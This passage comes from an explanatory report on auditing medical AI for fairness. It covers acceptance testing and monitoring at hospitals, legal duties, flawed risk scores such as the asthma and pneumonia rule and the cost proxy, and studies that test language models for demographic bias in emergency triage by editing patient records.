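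The same study describes a correction that worked in some hospital units but failed in others. The model used hospital records instead of images to predict which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. The researchers trained it on 80% of 17,641 patients from the general units of a Boston hospital and kept the rest for tuning and testing. Its accuracy in the general units differed by about 7 points between age groups. Adjusting the predictions to satisfy equalized odds cut the difference to 0.8 points. When they applied the same adjustment to patients in the hospital's cardiac units, the difference grew to 11.4 points, and the gap in equalized odds rose from 0.05 to 0.16. Before the adjustment, the model had performed relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units but relatively well for them in the cardiac units, so an adjustment that helped them in the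 general units would have been wrong for the cardiac units.

When fairness fails to transfer, it helps to look at each group separately. Yang and colleagues split an external gap into three parts:

external gap = home gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

One of their models was trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding". On that dataset, its rate of missed illness was 0.1 points higher in women than in men, an insignificant difference. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points in women and 0.8 points in men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. Most of the work of fixing the model would be finding out what was different about the images of women in Boston.

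### Choose a model before seeing the new hospital

A developer with data from only one hospital has to guess which version of a model will stay fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model, across 42 combinations of external dataset, label and attribute. They considered only models whose AUROC on the original hospital's data was close to that of the best ordinary model. For each rule, they measured how much larger the external fairness gap was for the chosen model than for the fairest available model, which a developer could identify only with the external data.

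Models differed in how accurately a probe could predict the patient's group from their embeddings. Choosing the model with the least accurate probe gave a smaller external gap, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap where it was trained (p = 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴). Among the training methods, adversarial removal gave the smallest external gaps, significantly smaller than those from ordinary training (p = 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁷).

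Those p-values are weaker evidence than they seem. The rank test cannot produce values that small from 42 results per rule, so the researchers must have run it on their 1,000 bootstrap resamples, and more resamples would then have made the p-values even smaller. The 42 combinations also share five datasets, so they are not independent. The rule is still worth trying, but the p-values don't show how much fairness a developer would gain from it.

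This result is compatible with Brown and colleagues' evidence that encoding is a poor guide to unfairness, because they compared models trained on different data. Yang and colleagues compared models that had learned the same label from the same data, so a model with less information about age had less to misuse. Encoding is therefore a reasonable way to choose between versions of one model, but it remains a poor way to judge a single model or to decide whether sex or age is the bigger problem.

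The correlations of up to 0.82 also do not prove that encoding caused the gaps. Judging by their p-values, each is based on roughly 24 to 34 models. A setting that reduces encoding may also change other things about a model, which is a problem for shortcut testing too.

Parikh and colleagues' warning against erasing an attribute completely also still applies. Yang and colleagues required a good AUROC, so they had already excluded any model that lost much of its accuracy along with the information about the group.

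### Run a local acceptance test

The hospital has to check the model, however carefully the developer chose it. An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), notes that a model the developer found to be fair in testing may not be fair in a new setting. Performance can differ even between two sites that both supplied training data. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) analysed a model that had won a mammography competition. The model's sensitivity was about 14 percentage points higher at one of the two sites in the competition data than at the other, although the site with the worse results had supplied more training images.

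The safest way to start is to run the model silently, scoring incoming images without showing doctors the scores. Schrouff and colleagues recommend such an observational period before a model influences care. For a rare disease, the hospital will also need archived images. At PadChest's pneumothorax prevalence of 0.3%, finding 160 cases in one patient group would take more than 50,000 images. Adding ill patients from the archive is fine for measuring sensitivity, as long as they resemble the patients the model will be used on, but it would distort the PPV, which depends on prevalence. A radiologist should check the labels on both the new and the archived images.

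**Sample size.** The hospital first sets a minimum for each group, say a sensitivity of 70%. With 160 ill patients in a group, there are three possible results:

| Cases detected out of 160 | 95% interval for sensitivity | Decision for this group |
|---|---|---|
| 124 or more | Entirely above 70% | Accept |
| 101 to 123 | Includes 70% | Collect more patients |
| 100 or fewer | Entirely below 70% | Stop |

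If the true sensitivity is 80%, a group of this size has about an 81% chance of passing at the first attempt, but the chance that four such groups all pass is only about 44%. Testing about 240 ill patients per group would raise the chance that all four pass to roughly 81%. Even then, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 7 points, so the hospital could not rule out a gap of 5 points. The hospital should do the same calculation for the false positive rate, using healthy patients.

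A new scanner can shift every score without changing how the model ranks patients. In that case, a new threshold can restore the original error rates. The hospital should choose the threshold using half of its sample and measure the error rates on the other half, because they tend to be slightly lower on the patients used to choose the threshold than on new patients.

A new threshold won't fully correct low sensitivity in every group. Kundu and colleagues trained a second model on mammograms from Emory University in Atlanta, and its sensitivity was lower in patients aged 80 or over. A separate threshold for these patients raised sensitivity by 4.7 points and lowered specificity by only 0.4 points, but their sensitivity remained well below the average.

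**Scanner and view.** The next check is whether the gap persists among patients imaged with the same scanner and view. View alone can make a large difference. The heart model that Bissoto and colleagues tested detected 59% of enlarged hearts in back-to-front images and 46% in front-to-back ones. When there are few patients per scanner, averaging the gaps within each scanner is better than testing each scanner separately. If the gap disappears within scanners, the solution may be to set a separate threshold for each machine or repair one of them; otherwise, the tests for shortcuts described earlier are needed.

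**A rule for stopping.** Before it starts, the hospital should write down the minimum acceptable performance, the largest acceptable gap between patient groups and the number of times it will look at the results. If it checks after every tenth patient and stops at the first good result, it will accept too many bad models. For two planned looks, a simple precaution is to use 97.5% intervals at each instead of 95%. The plan should also cover any group that is still undecided at the last look. The hospital should not count that group as having passed, but it could continue silent testing for the group or use the model there only alongside a full reading by a radiologist.

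### Monitor the model in use

A model that passes can still deteriorate when the hospital buys a scanner, changes how it treats a disease or starts to serve a different population. Kundu and colleagues tested a way to notice this, the CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum"), which factories have long used to detect faults in production. Instead of judging each batch of images separately, it adds up small shortfalls until they become convincing:

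Sᵢ = min(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ − μ + k)

Here mᵢ is the sensitivity in batch i, μ is the normal sensitivity, and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The chart raises an alarm when S falls below −h. Kundu and colleagues set h at four times the normal standard deviation between batches. A second sum detects increases in the same way.

Their Emory model had a sensitivity of 68%, and 3.4% of the images were positive. A batch of 1,000 images would contain about 34 positive ones, and the sensitivity measured on each batch would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, so h would be 32 points. If k is 4 points and sensitivity falls to 58%, each batch lowers S by about 6 points (58 − 68 + 4), and the alarm sounds after about six batches. A single batch with a sensitivity of 50% would lower S by 14 points, and normal batches would then bring it back towards zero.

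To test the chart, the researchers drew 200 batches of 1,000 mammograms from their dataset. After the hundredth batch, they raised the share of a group for which sensitivity was lower by 30 percentage points. They did this once with patients aged 80 or over and once with Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. The chart detected both changes quickly, with few false alarms. The result for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients is uncertain because the dataset contained only 67 positive images from this group, and the researchers call its sensitivity estimate unreliable.

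The simulation also leaves out the problem that matters most for fairness, which is a drop in the model's sensitivity within one group. Only the mix of patients changed, and the chart tracked overall sensitivity. If a group makes up 5% of the ill patients and its sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%, overall sensitivity falls by one percentage point. That is less than the allowance of 4 points, so the chart would hardly react.

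Hospitals could keep a separate chart for each group, but the charts for small groups would accumulate data slowly. If a group supplies 5% of the positive images, collecting 34 positive images from it would take 20,000 mammograms, and six such batches would take 120,000. For these groups, hospitals will have to pool their results or repeat the acceptance test at intervals.

Measuring sensitivity also requires a diagnosis, which may arrive months later, or never if neither the model nor the doctor suspected anything. Kundu and colleagues avoided this problem by counting images as positive if radiologists had rated them suspicious or worse, so their "sensitivity" partly measures agreement with radiologists. A hospital can track other figures immediately, such as the share of positive results in each group and on each scanner. A sudden change in these figures is a good reason to have a radiologist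 review a fresh sample, though it does not prove that the model has become less accurate. Any new scanner or software version should also trigger such a review automatically.

### Legal duties and reporting standards

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools". Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* lists screening, risk prediction and diagnosis among their uses. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* says that organisations covered by the rule must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use such tools. The text of this duty (45 CFR 92.210) refers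 to tools whose inputs measure a protected trait such as race or age. It is less clear how far the duty applies to an image model that detects such a trait without being given it.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only to the extent that they treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the duty on decision support tools, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

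However, enforcement against unintended racial gaps has become less certain. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Those rules had prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect even if nobody intended it, as is the case with most shortcuts. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) says the change applies only to Title VI and leaves the Section 1557 duty in place. It also notes that HHS removed a provision allowing special consideration of race to reach underserved groups. This removal may make separate decision thresholds by race legally riskier.

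The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the models as medical devices. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the agency did not require external validation and relied on the developer's assessment. FDA guidance is not binding, but in a January 2025 draft the agency recommended that developers report results for patient subgroups and plan how to monitor performance after sale.

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Developers of such a system must examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and must monitor the system after sale. Hospitals must monitor it in use. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

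Several voluntary standards describe what a study or dataset should disclose. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, and Bissoto and colleagues cite it as one of the guidelines that increasingly stress detailed subgroup analyses. PROBAST+AI helps readers judge whether such a study is likely to be biased. STANDING Together gives recommendations on documenting which patients a health dataset includes and which it leaves out.

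Public documents on approved devices fall far short of these standards. The FDA had approved 1,247 AI-assisted devices by May 2025. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review that found information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4% of approved devices, on age subgroups for fewer than 19%, and on socioeconomic factors for fewer than 1%. A hospital that wants error rates by patient group will usually have to ask the manufacturer for them or measure them itself.

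## Check risk scores and language models

Many clinical models use patient records instead of images. A risk score turns columns of data, such as age, diagnoses and test results, into a number. A language model takes the record as text and produces text. Both can use shortcuts, but the suspect features in a record are explicit, such as the type of insurance, the postcode, the number of tests a doctor ordered, or a label like "frequent visitor" in the notes. An auditor can therefore change one feature, keep everything else the same and see whether the output changes.

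Before running that test, the auditor should know which fault to look for. An unfair risk score may rely on a shortcut, predict the wrong thing, or use an attribute such as race directly, and each fault needs a different repair.

### A shortcut in the input: asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method learned simple rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Hospitals that relied on this rule to treat them at home would have withheld the care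 that kept them alive.

Asthma was a misleading predictor, much as a chest drain is for a pneumothorax detector, because patients with asthma received treatment that changed their outcomes. An ordinary accuracy test could not reveal the fault because the patients with asthma in the test data had also received intensive care, so the model's low risk scores for them would have looked correct.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The team decided not to use the networks on patients because, although it knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, it could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy was protective.

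Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed 14,199 of these patients, 10.9% of whom had died, with a model that people can read:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one of 46 features, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), so making the model readable did not reduce its performance here. It also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but this time a doctor could see the curve and delete or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, possibly for the same reason.

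Another curve shows that a model can use a doctor's decision to order a test as a clue. In the dataset, a patient's blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was recorded as zero if nobody had measured it or if staff assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors rarely order the test for people who look well. The model could not use this clue at a hospital that tests everyone.

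Deleting the asthma curve only partly repairs the model. It makes asthma neutral, but patients with asthma are at much higher risk if they stay at home. An expert has to supply the size of that added risk, because most of these patients went to intensive care and the records cannot show it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original model good for health insurers, who need to predict what happens under usual care, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

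The asthma case is good evidence of a shortcut, but the harm to patients with asthma remained a prediction because the researchers never used the networks on patients.

### A proxy in the target: cost instead of need

A risk score can also harm a group if its developers choose the wrong thing to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial score that American health systems used to find patients who would benefit from extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year.

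The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration. The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients (an average of 4.8 versus 3.8). Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

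The score predicted health costs, and the American health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are equally ill. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* notes that equal spending did not mean equal need. As a rough comparison, Black patients in the sample averaged 1.90 active chronic illnesses and $8,442 in annual costs, or about $4,400 per illness. White patients averaged 1.20 illnesses and $7,540, or about $6,300 per illness. Black patients also made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 against 4.94 a year) but more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19).

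This is not strictly shortcut learning, because the score could have predicted cost perfectly without a shortcut and still have ranked Black patients below white patients who were less ill. The harm is similar, though, because with one threshold for everyone, the programme misses a larger share of the Black patients who need it than of the white patients who do.

The developer has to change what the model predicts. The usual remedies for shortcuts, such as rebalancing the training data or removing race from the inputs, would not help here because the model would still predict cost. NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports that taking health status into account as well as spending can reduce the bias significantly.

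The two faults can overlap. In the pneumonia project, doctors needed to know who would die without hospital care, but the records contained deaths after whatever care each patient had received. That difference made asthma a misleading predictor.

### Direct use of a stated attribute

Some models use race or sex openly. For years, a standard equation for estimating kidney function multiplied the result for Black patients by 1.212, as SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) recounts. This raised a result of 55 to 67, above the common cut-off of 60 for kidney disease. Experts recommended an equation without race in 2021. Anyone could see the multiplier in the old formula without an audit, and the dispute was over whether it was medically justified.

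| Fault | How to find it | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in the input | Edit the feature, and ask what treatment usually accompanies it | The feature's effect on the score |
| Proxy in the target | Compare patients with equal scores on a direct measure of illness | The outcome that the model predicts |
| Direct use of an attribute | Read the formula, or edit the attribute | The attribute's effect, unless there is a medical reason for it |

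### How to run an edited-record test

Language models have no short formula to read, so researchers mostly test them by editing records:

1. **Choose cases and decide what should matter.** *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese language models, used 19 teaching cases with complaints such as chest pain and cough. The researchers chose problems that had little to do with a patient's social background, so the study could treat most changes in the answer as suspicious.
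2. **Write the versions.** Change only the attribute, and keep one version that doesn't mention it. The Chinese study varied sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, with two values for each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 versions of every case.
3. **Run every version several times.** A language model can give different answers to the same text. The Chinese study ran each prompt 25 times.
4. **Measure the noise.** Compare repeated answers to the same version to see how often they differ without any edit.
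5. **Count the changes in each direction.** If 8% of answers change and the changes split evenly, the model may simply be unstable. If seven out of eight go the same way, the edit probably has an effect.
6. **Calculate the uncertainty by case.** Running 120 cases 12 times each does not produce 1,440 independent patients.
7. **Check the answers against what happened to the patients,** if the records show it.

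The same procedure works for a risk score, except that the auditor changes the value in a column instead of a word. The auditor should watch for changes that create impossible patients. For example, changing "asthma" to "no asthma" while leaving three inhalers on the medication list creates a record unlike any in the training data, and the model's response to it may not be typical.

### Demographic labels in emergency cases

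The largest of these studies appeared in Nature Medicine in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often recommended no further testing for those described as low-income. They more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that these differences remained after correction for multiple statistical tests.

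A smaller preprint by the same team, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives a better idea of how much the effects varied. It used 500 invented cases and 23 patient backgrounds. The biggest effects concerned mental health. When a case described the patient as homeless, GPT-4o's average score on whether to recommend a mental health assessment rose by 0.84. If "no" and "yes" were one point apart, the share of cases in which the model recommended an assessment rose from at most 16% to at least 84%.

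In triage (deciding who needs care first), only two of the nine models showed significant differences, and these were about 0.05 points. One of them had a p-value of 0.035, which is weak evidence when a study compares 23 backgrounds in nine models. Describing these models as equally biased in every kind of decision would therefore be misleading.

### Stigmatising details and patients who got worse

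An October 2026 study, described in UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), tested whether such changes lead to mistakes. The researchers used emergency records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess to pair patients whose conditions seemed similarly severe at first. They asked three open language models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. With neutral clinical information, all three chose the higher-risk patient at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added details such as a psychiatric history or frequent emergency visits.

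*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that researchers made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Labelling the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor switched the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor label caused harmful changes in every model and at both hospitals. Race, language and insurance did not cause consistent harmful changes.

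This design is stronger than just comparing answers because the researchers knew which patient got worse. To find out whether a detail makes a model less accurate overall, an auditor would also need to add it to the other patient's record, where lowering the priority would be correct.

The study also compared neutral with stigmatising wording, and the stigmatising version did 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more damage. Some of that difference may come from the facts rather than the tone. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which a doctor would treat as different medical situations. A cleaner test would state the same facts in both versions.

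A stigmatising label that is more common in one patient group can produce a gap between groups, just as a chest drain can. Suppose that 20% of one group's deteriorating patients and 10% of another's are labelled frequent visitors, and that the label reverses 9.4% of decisions. The first group would have about 0.9 more harmful reversals per 100 comparisons.

### One word, and teams of models

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested teams of language models that discuss a case before deciding. The researchers took 120 emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess and changed only the word for the patient's race. Five copies of the same model each rated the case's urgency on a five-level scale. The copies then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step used their answers to make the decision. The researchers tried five models and four patterns of discussion.

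Before any discussion, the models' ratings differed between the Black and white versions in 6.2% to 10.6% of 1,440 comparisons per model. Some of these differences must be noise, because the models were set to vary their answers. Noise should affect both versions about equally, so subtracting one direction from the other gives a better estimate of the effect of race:

| Model | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Net share of comparisons |
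|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 127 | 26 | 7.0% |
| Llama | 99 | 11 | 6.1% |
| MedGemma | 93 | 24 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 | 80 | 25 | 3.8% |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 | 2.6% |

After discussion, the teams still rated the Black version as more urgent in all 20 combinations of model and discussion pattern, by an average of 0.019 to 0.069 levels. If every change were a single level, that would amount to two to seven more urgent ratings per 100 patients. The direction is convincing because it was the same in all five models, but the 20 results are not independent, since they all come from the same 120 cases.

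Wang and colleagues also conclude that every model has at least one discussion pattern that amplifies the gap. This conclusion is weaker because they counted a pattern as amplifying if the gap was at least as large after discussion as before. With four patterns per model, chance alone would usually produce one. For Qwen3 with fully open discussion, the gap grew from 0.044 to 0.047, equivalent to one rating changing by one level across 360 pairs.

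The researchers' attempts to correct the gap are more useful to a hospital. Telling the final step to be fair, or removing race from the text it received, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels, because the ratings from the earlier steps already reflected the patient's race. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of 20 combinations. Removing race from the record at the start necessarily eliminated the gap, because it made the two versions identical, and barely changed accuracy. Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. In a further run, the researchers collected 1,983 explanations from pairs where the decisions differed, and none mentioned race.

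The UT Southwestern study found no consistent harm from adding race, but it counted different things from this study, so the results may not conflict. If the word "Black" makes a model rate a patient as more urgent, adding it to the record of someone who later deteriorates will help that patient, so it would not count as a harmful change.

### What an edited-record test can miss

A model that ignores the word "Black" may still respond to an insurance type, a postcode or a record of emergency visits. In Obermeyer and colleagues' sample, Black patients made almost twice as many emergency visits as white patients, so a model that gave frequent visitors lower priority could disadvantage Black patients even if race was never mentioned. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tests triage models with such clues. An auditor can edit several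 related clues together, but can rarely be sure they have found them all.

A changed answer may also be medically justified. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same description of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, and changed only the patient's age and sex:

| Model | Young women sent to emergency care | Men of the same age |
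|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The models tended to diagnose the women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain that is more common in women of childbearing age. For the men, they considered a tumour or other growth. It is reasonable to use sex to judge which diagnosis is more likely, but much harder to justify sending almost none of the women to emergency care. A woman with these symptoms can also have a tumour, and the models rated the symptoms as similarly severe in both sexes. The difference disappeared at age 65. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, so the result shows how large such an effect can be but not how often it occurs.

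Finally, a difference between two answers does not show which one is wrong. Wang and colleagues compared the models' ratings with the urgency that hospital staff had recorded for 60 of the cases, and found almost equal accuracy for the Black and white versions. But staff make mistakes too, and *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* cites evidence that Black men are 41% more likely than white women to receive too low a priority. If the recorded ratings contain that bias, researchers cannot use them to tell whether a higher rating for a Black patient is an error or corrects for the bias.

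Whether a patient later got worse is a better measure than the staff's rating, but it also depends on treatment. A patient may have avoided getting worse because staff saw them immediately, just as intensive care saved the patients with asthma. A hospital should therefore have doctors review a sample of the cases where the answers differed, and separately measure the model's error rates in each patient group on unedited records.
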